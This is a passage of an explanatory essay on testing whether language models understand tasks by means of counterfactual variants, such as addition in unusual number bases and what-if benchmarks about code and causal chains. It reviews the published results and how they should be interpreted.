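In *Building machines that learn and think like people* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues applied a similar idea to computers. In the Atari game Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, catches fish for extra points and has to get inside the igloo before time runs out. People grasp the basics within minutes, while a neural network trained to raise its score reached less than 10 percent of human performance in a controlled session. Lake and colleagues pointed out that people can also quickly switch to new goals, such as getting the lowest possible score, getting as close as possible to a given score without going over, finishing each level at the last possible moment or catching as many fish as they can. None of these goals changes how the ice and the fish behave, so a player who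 has learned how the game works can plan for any of them. Knowing only which moves raise the score would be little help.

These goals were examples in an argument and were not tested in an experiment. Testing them would have been difficult because the network received only the images on the screen, so nobody could tell it that the goal had changed. We can describe a change to a language model in its prompt, but we then have to check whether the model has registered it.

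### Asking what-if questions directly

The philosophical accounts also suggest a simpler test, which is to ask what-if questions and mark the answers. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, along these lines. They treat understanding as an ability to do certain things, whatever goes on inside the person or machine, and point out that we judge people's understanding by exams and exercises and rarely by the mechanisms underneath. On their definition, how well an agent understands a phenomenon depends on how far the agent

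- has a sufficiently complete representation of it,
- can give explanations of it that are consistent and fit the evidence, and
- can draw a broad range of relevant, correct conclusions about how it would differ in other circumstances.

Each part has its own kind of question. What-questions require facts, such as the charge of the electron, and why-questions require explanations, such as why both hedgehogs and bears hibernate. What-if questions rank highest, because answering them takes a good explanation and some knowledge of where it applies. Barman and colleagues illustrate two sorts of what-if question with a weight on a spring. We can ask how the period would change if the spring were stiffer, which alters a variable in the usual model (a spring four times as stiff halves the period). We can also ask what would happen if the spring broke, but that change comes from outside the model,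 so the formula for the period no longer applies.

One objection is that what-if questions would be enough by themselves. Barman and colleagues reply that anyone who can answer them should also be able to answer why-questions, but that the reverse doesn't hold. Without the easier questions, the benchmark would give a system that can explain something, but can't reason about changes to it, the same score as one that understands nothing. This is a good reason to keep the easier questions, but the claim that answering what-if questions implies being able to answer why-questions is less secure. The person with the memorised table of pendulum periods can answer what-if questions about any length in the table but can't explain any of the answers. Barman and colleagues recommend varied questions whose answers are hard to find online, which would help against memorised answers but not rule them out.

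Barman and colleagues want experts in each science to write the questions, and they would combine the answers into a weighted score, with thresholds that depend on the context. Their paper is a proposal and reports no results. Part of it responds to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* by Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022). They count a machine as understanding a theory if it can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context. They also suggest having the machine teach a student and then having a referee try to tell the two apart by their explanations. Barman and colleagues object that a teacher and a student who were equally wrong would pass. They would rather test the student before and after the lessons, and test the teacher separately.

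More recently, *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduced WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open what-if questions. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 the humanities and social sciences, and 28 a mixture. Each question states its altered premise and has its own marking scheme, because there is no single right conclusion. These questions are closer than base-9 sums to the ones philosophers have in mind, but marking the answers requires more judgment than checking a sum.

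### A task and its conditions

Wu and colleagues mostly chose tasks with definite answers, and they describe their test in a compact notation. A task is a function f_w(x), where *x* is the input and *w* stands for the conditions in force, which they call a "world model". The value of the function is the right answer. For addition, *x* could be the pair 27 and 62, and *w* includes the number base:

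f_w(27, 62) = 89 when *w* is base 10

f_w(27, 62) = 100 when *w* is base 9

Conventional tests of machine-learning systems keep the conditions *w* fixed and try new inputs *x*. This works only if the inputs are new to the model, but a model trained on much of the web may already have seen them. Wu and colleagues instead keep the task *f* fixed and change *w*. They write h(f, w, x) for the model's answer, meaning the output it assigns the highest probability after a prompt describing the task and the conditions. If accuracy drops between versions that are about equally hard, they attribute the drop to overfitting, which here means that the model has learned a method tied to the default conditions.

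The inputs can't always stay the same when *w* changes. Base 10 has 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numerals, but base 9 has only 5,184, because it lacks the digit 9, and base 11 has 12,100, because it has an extra digit. The test therefore compares one collection of sums with another instead of comparing the same pair of numerals across bases.

The test also needs a way to check that the model has registered the altered condition. A model that ignores the words "base 9" will answer 89, but so will one that registers them and still carries at ten. The answer is evidence about how the model adds only in the second case. Wu and colleagues therefore add a comprehension check, g_w, an easier task under the same stated conditions. Its answer must differ between the default and altered conditions. For addition, they ask for the next whole number after a given one. The number after 18 is 19 in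 base 10 but 20 in base 9. The number after 14 is 15 in both, so that question alone would be useless. A model that consistently carries after the digit 8, and only there, has at least registered the new base.

The study has eleven tasks, each with a check of this kind.

| Task | Default condition | Altered condition | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next whole number |
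| Work out what a program does | Python, which numbers items from 0 | "ThonPy", an invented language that numbers them from 1 | Run very simple programs |
| Write a program | Python | ThonPy | The same simple programs |
| Find the main subject and verb | English word order | Other word orders | Put simple sentences back in the usual order |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises that mostly fit common sense | Premises that violate it | Say whether the original or the rewritten premise is true |
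| Give the coordinates of objects | Usual compass directions | Swapped, rotated or shuffled directions | State the new directions |
| Draw an object by writing code | Upright | Upside down or rotated | Add a line at the top of the picture |
| Finger chords on a guitar or ukulele | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Give the first three notes on each string |
| Find a given note of a melody | Usual key | Another key | Find a given note of the scale |
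| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | Say where those pieces start |
| Complete a trio of cards in the game SET | Each attribute is the same on all three cards or different on all three | The number of symbols must be neither | Judge a trio under each rule |

A comprehension check has to be simpler than the task but still depend on the altered condition, and Wu and colleagues rely on intuition to find one. In one check for ThonPy, the model has to say what the program `print("qrstu"[4])` displays. The answer is *u* in Python, which counts from 0, and *t* in ThonPy, which counts from 1. But answering also takes a little programming skill, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model has misread the rule.

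A right answer to the check also leaves some doubt. A model may know that 20 follows 18 in base 9 but fail to connect this with carrying. We could say that it has taken in the condition but doesn't grasp what follows from it, or that it hasn't fully taken in the condition. A check that covered everything that follows from the condition would be as hard as the task, so where "taking in" stops and the task begins is partly a matter of judgement.

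### Which answers should change

Researchers have used "counterfactual" for several kinds of change, and a system that understands a task shouldn't respond to all of them in the same way. If we reword 27 + 62 as a story about a baker who has 27 rolls and bakes 62 more, the answer should still be 89. If we change an input so that the baker starts with 28 rolls, the same rule should give 90.

Renaming the symbols makes a sum look much stranger without changing the calculation. If the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9, then 27 + 62 = 89 becomes CH + GC = IJ. A change to the rule can be harder to notice. In base 9, 27 + 62 keeps its familiar digits, but the answer becomes 100. Some answers should still stay the same, such as 14 + 23, which is 37 in both base 9 and base 10 because neither column reaches nine.

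When a premise is changed, the right answer depends on whether we ask if the conclusion is true or if it follows from the premises. Take the argument that all dogs are mammals and Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal. If we replace "mammal" with "reptile" throughout, the conclusion is false of any real dog, but it still follows. If we replace the word only in the first premise, the conclusion is still true, but it no longer follows. Someone who decides whether a conclusion follows by whether it sounds true will get both cases wrong.

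A good test therefore needs both changes that should alter the answer and changes that shouldn't. A system that always answers 89 would pass any number of rewordings but fail when the problem is in base 9. Max Wertheimer used the term "rho relation" for relations that matter, such as the one between the length of the crosspiece and the distance between the uprights in a toy bridge made of blocks. The colour of the blocks doesn't affect whether the bridge stands. Dellsén's examples also support using both kinds of change, because on his account understanding includes knowing what makes *no* difference.

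Some changes also let a system avoid the new conditions. Wu and colleagues give the example of a logic problem about dogs that they changed to be about headphones. A model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and reproduce a memorised answer to the original problem. They found no good way to forbid this, and they suspect that it partly explains why models did well on their altered logic problems. ThonPy is harder to translate back, because subtracting 1 from every index works for lists but not for Python's dictionaries, which look items up by label instead of by position. Translating a problem back can itself reflect understanding, since a person who does it may know that the validity of an argument doesn't depend on its subject. It undermines the test when the system then reproduces a memorised answer instead of working one out.

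### Changing a variable or replacing a convention

Woodward's interventions don't change how a system works, so the pendulum formula still holds when we lengthen the string. Switching to base 9 seems different, because it replaces the convention of counting in tens with another one. The equivalent for a pendulum might be to ask what its period would be if periods were proportional to length instead of the square root of length. Someone could understand real pendulums very well without being able to answer that question.

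Wu and colleagues deal with this by treating *w* as one more variable. They picture a process in which the conditions influence both which inputs occur and which output is right. They compare changing *w* with Pearl's do-operator, the mathematical counterpart of an intervention, though they call the comparison informal. The comparison suits addition well because the general rule for carrying stays the same when *w* goes from ten to nine, just as the pendulum formula does when the string gets longer.

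The test therefore requires an assumption beyond the philosophical account. The answer must depend on the altered condition, and a system competent at the task should represent that dependence instead of having one value of *w* built into its method.

The answer to a sum clearly depends on the base, since 89 is right in one base and wrong in another. A base is not a cause, but Grimm and Dellsén both allow dependence relations that aren't causal. There is also reason to expect a competent system to represent the base, because the base is part of the explanation of ordinary decimal sums. We carry at ten, for example, because each column counts groups ten times as large as those in the column to its right. Wu and colleagues argue that an ideal learner would form general abstractions, such as the concept of addition, and apply them in new conditions. They compare this with physicists who use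 mathematics to make predictions about universes very different from ours.

The claim about competence is easier to dispute. A shepherd who counts with Roman numerals can know that 27 sheep and 62 sheep make 89 sheep without having met a system with columns. If the shepherd fails at base 9, this shows a gap in understanding place-value notation, not addition. Also, almost anything can be part of *w*. If we stipulate that "+" now means multiplication, a person who goes on adding has missed an instruction but hasn't shown a gap in their understanding of addition.

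So we need a reason to alter one condition and not another, and that reason will depend on the sort of understanding we are interested in. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025), which extends the proposal by Barman and colleagues to technology, similarly argues that different types of technological understanding correspond to different sets of relevant what-if questions. For example, a clock's owner should know what happens if nobody winds it, while its maker should also know what happens if a gear has one tooth fewer.

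The assumption seems reasonable when the altered condition helps to explain why the default answers are right, as the base does for sums. The test is then evidence about whether the system grasps *that explanation*, here why columns carry, and weaker evidence about its grasp of addition in general. Some of the eleven tasks hardly need the assumption. In "drop-D" tuning, a guitarist lowers the lowest string two semitones, from E to D. Each fret still raises the note by one semitone, so the G that was at the third fret is now at the fifth. Retuning a string is an ordinary intervention on an instrument. Swapping the knights and bishops in chess is similar, because the pieces move as before from a different starting position.

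The altered rule in SET is a harder case because no deeper fact about cards explains the original rule. The game's inventor simply chose to require that the numbers on three cards be all the same or all different. A system that keeps applying this rule after we have changed it is probably following a habit, but it is difficult to name a dependence relation, other than the rule itself, that the system has failed to grasp.

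### From a drop to a conclusion

With the extra assumption in place, we can set out the argument from a drop in accuracy to a lack of understanding:

1. A system that grasps what the answers to a task depend on, including the altered condition, will do about as well on the variant as on the default task, as long as premises 2 to 4 hold.
2. The system has taken in the altered condition.
3. The variant is no harder than the default task.
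4. Nothing else interferes with the system's performance on the variant.
5. The system does clearly worse on the variant.
6. Therefore, the system doesn't fully grasp what the answers depend on.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the drop in scores but rejects the conclusion must reject one of the first four premises. The scores establish only premise 5. The comprehension check supports premise 2, and the other premises need separate support. For instance, Wu and colleagues concede that base-11 addition involves an extra digit and that sums in base 9 have more digits on average, so premise 3 may not hold exactly even for simple arithmetic.

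A famous experiment with water jars shows why we need premise 4. As the National Research Council reports, participants had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100, which they could reach by filling the largest jar and pouring off 21, then 3, then 3 again. After five problems with this solution, participants got jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The short solution is 23 − 3, but on problems of this kind 74 percent of the adults used the long method, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3. None of the adults who had skipped the five earlier problems did. The first group presumably understood that taking 3 from 23 leaves 20, but kept using the long method out of habit. In this case the habit only slowed them down, since the long method also gives the right amount.

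Premise 5 also assumes that the system has learned the default task. Many early studies of LOGO, a programming language for children, found that learning it didn't improve pupils' problem-solving elsewhere. The National Research Council points out that many of these studies hadn't checked how much LOGO the pupils knew, and when later researchers did check, they found that pupils had often learned too little for it to transfer.

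The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a system may do well on a variant without grasping the dependence relations involved. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. People who do the same tasks usually don't notice such patterns. A good score may therefore be decent evidence of understanding in a person but much weaker evidence in a machine, which could have reached the same answers in a way no person would.

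## What-if questions within a fixed causal structure

Switching from base 10 to base 9 replaces a convention, so a test that uses this switch needs an assumption that isn't in the philosophical accounts. Other researchers keep the rules fixed and change the value of one variable, as Woodward does when he asks about a longer pendulum. This is closer to the philosophical criterion, but these what-if questions differ in how much the solver has to work out before making the change.

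### Changing a variable and revisiting a case

Vashishtha and colleagues use a lawn and a sprinkler to explain Pearl's distinction between interventional and counterfactual questions. An interventional question is only about what happens when we set a variable, such as whether the grass would be dry if we made sure the sprinkler was off. A counterfactual question starts from a particular case. Suppose the sprinkler was on one morning and the grass was wet. We can ask whether the grass would have been dry *that* morning with the sprinkler off, and the answer depends on something we haven't been told, such as whether it had also rained.

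For example, let *y* = *x* + *u*, where *x* is a variable we can set, *y* is the outcome, and *u* is everything else that affects the outcome. Suppose we can't see *u* but know it is equally likely to be any whole number from −3 to 3. If we set *x* to 4 in a new case, *y* could be any whole number from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.

Now take a past case in which *x* was 2 and *y* was 5. What would *y* have been if *x* had been 4? The steps are the same as for the caterer's bill:

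1. Infer the hidden background: *u* = 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change *x* from 2 to 4 and keep *u* at 3.
3. Recompute the outcome: *y* = 4 + 3 = 7.

The answer is a single number because we can work out *u* from the observed outcome. If we ignore that outcome, the answer could again be anything from 1 to 7. Pearl writes P(*y* | do(*x*)) for the probability of an outcome when we set *x*, and P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′) for the probability of that outcome had we set *x* in a case where we observed *x*′ and *y*′.

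You can get the answer without calculating *u*. Because *u* is the same before and after the change, raising *x* by 2 raises *y* by 2, from 5 to 7. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, show that a similar shortcut exists whenever the observation and the rule together determine the hidden value. They also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on *y* = β*x* + *u*. Each sequence listed pairs of *x* and *y* with the same slope β, and the network had to predict what *y* would have been in one specified pair if *x* had taken a given new value. Given enough pairs, a 12-layer network came close to the lowest possible error. A version without attention, the component that lets a network draw on earlier parts of a sequence, did no better than guessing the average. So this type of network can learn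 to answer counterfactual questions, at least for simple equations that it is trained on, but these results don't show whether general-purpose language models have learned to do so.

### Programs with a hidden number

To find out, Vashishtha and colleagues wrote pairs of questions about short computer programs. In one example from their paper, *r* is a hidden whole number from 2 to 8. If *x* is more than 15, the program returns *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5, and *x* × *r* otherwise. If *x* is 15 or less, it returns *r* − *x*. Suppose the program returned −4 when *x* was 10. Then *r* must be 6, and if *x* had been 20, the program would have returned 120. Without the observed output, the answer could be any of seven numbers (22, 23, 24, 100, 120, 140 and 160). The interventional version of such a question gives the value of *r*.

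Sometimes several hidden values fit the observation. If this program returned only the remainder after dividing its result by 4, an output of 0 for *x* = 10 would mean that *r* was either 2 or 6. For *x* = 20 the output could then be 2 or 0, and a full answer has to give both. The strictest score, exact match, counts an answer as right only if it lists every possible output and nothing else. These are the exact-match scores of four models on the counterfactual questions, in percent:

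| Model | Short if-else programs | Longer if-else programs | Three hidden values | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 54.9 | 73.0 | 41.3 | 58.5 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |

Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models such as o4-mini and QwQ-32B are nearly perfect on the interventional questions about code but score less than half on the counterfactual ones. Their table supports this only for programs with three hidden values. In one printed question of that kind, the model has to work back from the single output 3640 to three unknown numbers without being told their range. That makes it hard to know when a list of possible answers is complete.

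The other gaps are real, but the two versions of a question also differ in how many steps they take to answer. One of the printed while-loop programs repeats a few lines *x* times. With *x* = 10 it returned 36, and the question is what it would have returned with *x* = 8. If we know that *r* is 9, we go through the loop eight times and get 23. If we don't, we first have to find the value of *r* that gives 36 after ten rounds. Trying 8 gives 35 and 10 gives 37, and each attempt takes ten rounds of addition and comparison. A model could fully understand what it has to do and still make a mistake by losing track of the steps.

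The word problems, such as the caterer's bill with an unstated fee, are a fairer comparison because the hidden value takes only a few lines to find. GPT-4o got 93.1 percent of them right when the hidden value was stated and 68.6 percent when it had to be inferred. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.1 to 82.2 percent. Some drop is expected, because finding the hidden value roughly doubles the arithmetic. If GPT-4o made independent slips at the same rate in both halves, it would score about 87 percent (0.931 × 0.931), well above its actual score. But the same rough estimate gives about 64 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 79.7 percent when the value was stated and 73.1 percent when it had to be inferred. The extra arithmetic is therefore not enough to explain GPT-4o's drop, though it could easily account for Qwen's.

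### Chains of invented causes

In *CounterBench*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could follow a chain of causes when general knowledge was no help. Their 1,200 yes-or-no questions link five to nine events with invented names such as "Ziklo". In the simplest type, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on until the last event causes Y. The model must say whether Y would occur if X did not, and the expected answer is no. Harder questions change several events at once, nest one supposition inside another, or add an event that affects both X and Y.

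The answers were evenly split between yes and no, so guessing would score about 50 percent. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o scored 52.8 percent and DeepSeek-V3 51.9. The best of the ten models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached 68.0. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. This guarantees exactly 50 percent in those categories, so its scores there are little evidence of how well it can follow a chain.

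The prompt made a large difference to some models. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to extract the causal graph, classify the question and then work through it formally, its score rose to 75.8 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 89.9 percent with a more detailed procedure that also had it check its steps and go back when one failed. A prompt adds no training, so the models must already have been able to carry out the individual steps, even though they rarely combined them without being told to.

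Newer models do much better on CounterBench than the original ones. *The Illusion of What If* reports scores between 76.7 and 85.7 percent for the six models it tested, including 83.6 for GPT-5.5. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the wording of the questions. The sample questions don't specify that the listed causes are the only ones. In ordinary English, "X causes V1" doesn't rule out other causes, so a careful reader could say that Y might have occurred anyway.

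The simplest CounterBench questions contain no hidden information, so Vashishtha and colleagues would call them interventional. GPT-4o's near-chance score on CounterBench therefore doesn't fit the idea that models are good at interventions and bad only at inferring hidden information. But it handled interventions well in word problems about lunches and fundraisers, where the rules were explicit and the answer was a number.

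### Scoring each stage separately

A single score for the final answer can't show where a model went wrong. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, therefore divided the work into four tasks and gave the model the correct answers to the earlier tasks each time. They illustrate the idea with a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. With tutoring, the student would have studied nine hours and scored 85. A model has to

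- identify the variables: the one that changes (tutoring), the background that stays fixed (family income), the intermediate step (hours of study) and the outcome (the exam score),
- draw arrows showing which variables affect which,
- state the new value of the variable that changes, and
- work out the new intermediate value and the new outcome.

Yang and colleagues applied this scheme to eleven existing datasets and seven models. The models mostly scored above 90 out of 100 on drawing the arrows and were generally good at spotting the change. But once the variables are labeled, the arrows follow much the same pattern in every problem, so the high arrow scores are less impressive than they seem. Models did worse at identifying the variables and working out the consequences.

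Two of the datasets are especially relevant here. One consists of Wu and colleagues' sums, with the number base as the variable. In the other, models predict what a program will do under an altered coding rule. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds.

| Model | Sums: identify the change | Sums: new intermediate value | Sums: new outcome | Code: identify the change | Code: new intermediate value | Code: new outcome |
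|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| o4-mini | 84.9 | 85.8 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 73.4 | 66.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.6 | 76.3 | 70.6 | 68.9 | 63.6 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78.3 | 74.0 | 67.5 | 62.1 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.9 | 72.1 | 65.4 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.7 | 69.8 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.3 | 59.1 | 52.4 | 67.8 | 47.7 | 41.2 |

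("Identify the change" here means finding the variable and its original value, which belongs to the first task.)

Every model scored lower on the outcome than on the intermediate value, as expected if errors accumulate along a chain. Llama 4 Scout identified the changed variable in the code problems almost as well as GPT-5 did, but scored 30 points lower than GPT-5 on the outcome. GPT-5 derived the outcome in code about as well as it identified the variable. Across all eleven datasets, GPT-5's outcome scores ranged from 69.4 for writing code to 88.0 for everyday what-if questions.

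These figures can't be read as the percentage of sums a model got right. It is also unclear what the "intermediate value" of a base-9 sum should be, and some of the reference answers elsewhere are debatable. In one problem, a person collapses while running a marathon, and the expected intermediate cause is dehydration. Under one prompting method, models answered "overexertion" or "lack of training". Yang and colleagues treat this as overthinking, but a doctor might well accept either answer.

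### Running a program forwards and backwards

Someone who grasps how a program works should be able to say what it does with a given input and how to change the input to make it do something else. For example, a program might print "cold" for temperatures below 10 degrees and "warm" otherwise. Given 15, it runs the line that prints "warm". To make it run the line that prints "cold", we could change the input to 5.

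In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models both kinds of question about each of 445 programs. For the forward question, the model has to say exactly which lines run. For the backward question, it is shown a part of the program that didn't run and has to alter the input so that the program reaches it. The backward question isn't counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because nothing is hidden.

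Many models passed only one of the two questions. On 100 programs of medium difficulty, Qwen2.5-32B found a working input for 64 but listed the right lines for only 11. Llama 3.2 3B found an input for 21 and never listed exactly the right lines. Hasanov and colleagues argue that getting both right is a better sign of a causal understanding of the program. The results for those 100 programs give some reason for caution. The last column below shows the joint score we would expect if success on one question were unrelated to success on the other, calculated by multiplying the two separate scores.

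| Model | Right lines (%) | Working input (%) | Both (%) | Expected if unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83 | 84 | 69 | 69.7 |
| Grok 4 | 78 | 85 | 65 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79 | 77 | 59 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 69 | 41 | 34.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 21 | 61 | 13 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11 | 64 | 8 | 7.0 |

Except for Gemini's, the joint scores are almost exactly what they would be if success on one question were unrelated to success on the other. A model that used the same picture of how a program works to answer both questions should tend to get both right or both wrong. Even without a shared picture, there should be some overlap because some programs are harder than others. So either the models don't use the same picture for both questions, or most of their errors have little to do with how well they grasp the program.

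There is some evidence for the second explanation. An answer to the forward question counts as wrong if it misses a single line. On the backward question, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini failed mostly because they gave no answer or used the wrong format. GPT-5 Mini also improved from 77 to 93 percent on these programs when Hasanov and colleagues left out the original input and asked for any input that reached the target. Both versions accepted any such input as correct, so the model did worse when it had more information. A few errors were different, such as when Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes confused two similar Python commands for splitting text and so was wrong about what the program's behaviour depended on.

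*Better Think Thrice* proposes a check that needs no answer key. The model answers a question, changes one of its conditions and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. For the caterer's bill, it might change the order from six trays to eleven, then back to six. The first and third answers should agree. On a set of school maths problems, most of the small models tested were right more often than they were consistent, while on short programs they were generally consistent more often than right. The paper takes the maths result as a sign that models had memorised answers.

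It is difficult to conclude much from this check, whether the model passes or fails. In the printed examples where the model failed, it had undone the change incorrectly, which is a mistake in rewriting the question. When the model passes, its middle answer may still be wrong, because undoing the change restores the original question regardless of that answer. The model can also see its first answer and repeat it. *Better Think Thrice* warns about this shortcut when developers reward consistency in training, and suggests separating the three steps as a remedy.

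### Long chains without a fixed answer

Most what-if questions that people ask, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted, don't come with an equation or a program. In WhatIfBench, from *The Illusion of What If*, a model answers such questions with a written explanation, and another model, GPT-5.4, marks it in two ways. It breaks the explanation into claims and checks whether the text supports each causal link between them. It also scores the answer against the question's own marking scheme, for example on whether it keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two.

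GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. GLM-5.1 scored lowest, with 52.0. Among answers scoring below 60, the most common fault in every model was a causal gap, where the answer asserted a consequence without showing how it would come about. Causal gaps appeared in 49 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Drifting from the premise was less common, at 14.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and between 30 and 39 percent for the others.

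A model may leave a causal link out of its explanation even if it can work that link out. People skip steps too, especially when asked only to answer "carefully and directly", as the models were here. The check on causal links tests whether the text supports a link, not whether the link is true, so a coherent but false story could score well. The marking seems reasonably stable. The final scores correlated at 0.83 with human judgments, and a marker from another company, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked the six models in the same order. But WhatIfBench has no matching set of ordinary questions, so we can't tell how many of the gaps come from the altered premise and how many would appear in any long explanation.

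### A missing dependence or a failed step

A model that answers a what-if question wrongly may not represent how the outcome depends on the variable, or it may represent this well enough but make a mistake while working out the answer. Most of the evidence so far fits the second explanation better. Chen and colleagues classified the errors that models made with the more structured prompt, and 86 percent occurred after the model had correctly identified what caused what.

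Vashishtha and colleagues looked at this more directly by having o4-mini separately rate the plan and the calculations in models' written reasoning. A good plan was to infer the hidden value, make the change and then recompute. Larger Qwen models calculated better than smaller ones but didn't plan better. However, the ratings favour one strategy. The list of typical failures includes trying every possible hidden value, which is a sound method when there are only seven.

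They then trained small models on short if-else programs and tested them on other kinds. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning improved from 13.9 to 59.0 percent on if-else programs, but fell from 3.3 to 2.1 percent on while loops. The imitation apparently taught it what such reasoning looks like for one type of program. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, the same model reached 67.8 percent on if-else programs and 8.1 percent on while loops. It also improved on word problems, although it had trained only on code. According to the ratings, this model usually had the right plan for the loops but made mistakes in the calculation. If the ratings are correct, its low score on loops came mostly from calculation errors rather than from a wrong approach.

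Some errors do look like a failure to see what the answer depends on. In one trace printed by Vashishtha and colleagues, the model abandons the search for the hidden value as too complicated, assumes that *r* is 3, and continues. Even if its later arithmetic is correct, the answer no longer depends on what was observed. This is like answering "4, on average" to a question about the case in which *y* was 5.

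A better-matched comparison would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could reveal the hidden number but ask for the program's output at both *x* = 10 and *x* = 8, so the interventional question also requires two runs of the loop. They could also keep the number hidden and make the loop very short. A model that still failed would probably not have grasped why the observed output mattered.

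## Addition and multiplication in unusual number bases

A model has fewer opportunities to make mistakes when adding in an unusual base than when reasoning through a long chain of causes. Two-digit addition has two columns and one right answer, and the prompt contains all the information needed. A model that adds well in base 10 but badly in base 9 has either failed to apply the new base or made a mistake in a very short calculation.

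### GPT-4 in 2023

Wu and colleagues gave their four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases, and they also gave longer sums to GPT-4, the strongest of the four. The comprehension check asked for the next whole number, with 200 questions per base. GPT-4 got these percentages right:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
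| Two digits, answering at once | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Two digits, chain of thought | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Three digits, chain of thought | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| Four digits, chain of thought | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

With chain of thought, the drop on two-digit sums ranged from 24.2 points in base 16 to 59.6 points in base 9. Misreading the base can't explain much of the drop. GPT-4 gave the wrong next number in 10 percent of the base-9 checks. Even if it misread the base just as often in the sums and got all of those sums wrong, that would account for only about 10 of the 59.6 points.

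The other three models did much worse, but their results are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 fell from 99.0 percent in base 10 to 12.6 percent in base 8, although it passed 96.5 percent of the base-8 checks, so it usually recognized the base. Claude fell from 98.7 percent in base 10 to 0.9 percent in base 9, but it passed only 47.5 percent of the base-9 checks. Wu and colleagues argue that a fall from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy still points strongly to a method that works only in base 10, and that passing the check in base 10 but failing it in base 9 is itself a sign of overfitting. Both points are reasonable, but Claude may often have ignored the stated base, so GPT-4's scores are better evidence.

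### Common bases and nearby bases

GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. If it had added by slightly adjusting its decimal method, we would expect it to do best in bases 9 and 11, where the carry comes one unit sooner or later than in base 10.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to how often each base occurs in training text. Computers store data as ones and zeros, which programmers often shorten by writing each group of three as one base-8 digit or each group of four as one base-16 digit. Unix file permissions use base 8, for example, and web colour codes use base 16. Bases 9 and 11 have few practical uses. When answering immediately, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Claude scored 22.3 percent in base 8 and 32.4 percent in base 16, but only 0.2 percent in base 9 and 6.6 percent in base 11.

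How often each base appears in the training text is a more plausible explanation for this pattern than how difficult each base is, although without that text this is an informed guess. Base 16 needs six letters as extra digits (A to F), while base 11 needs only one, so letters should cause more trouble in base 16. Yet with chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 17.5 points higher in base 16 than in base 11.

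However, the advantage of a common base depends on how many digits the numbers have. GPT-4 scored 35.4 points higher in base 16 than in base 9 with two-digit numbers, but only 1 point higher with three digits and 5.5 points lower with four. One possible reason is that programmers usually write a byte, a small unit of computer data, as exactly two base-16 digits, so training text may contain far more short base-16 numbers than long ones. GPT-4 scored higher in base 8 than in base 9 at every length.

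Seeing a base often could help a model store the answers to common sums or learn a more reliable procedure for that base. Stored answers can't fully explain GPT-4's accuracy in base 10, where it got 83.4 percent of sums of two four-digit numbers right, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of such numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) makes a similar point about Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model that can add seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time. There are around 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than any training text could contain. These models must have a procedure for base 10, though using one that works *only* in base 10 would still be recitation.

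### Longer sums

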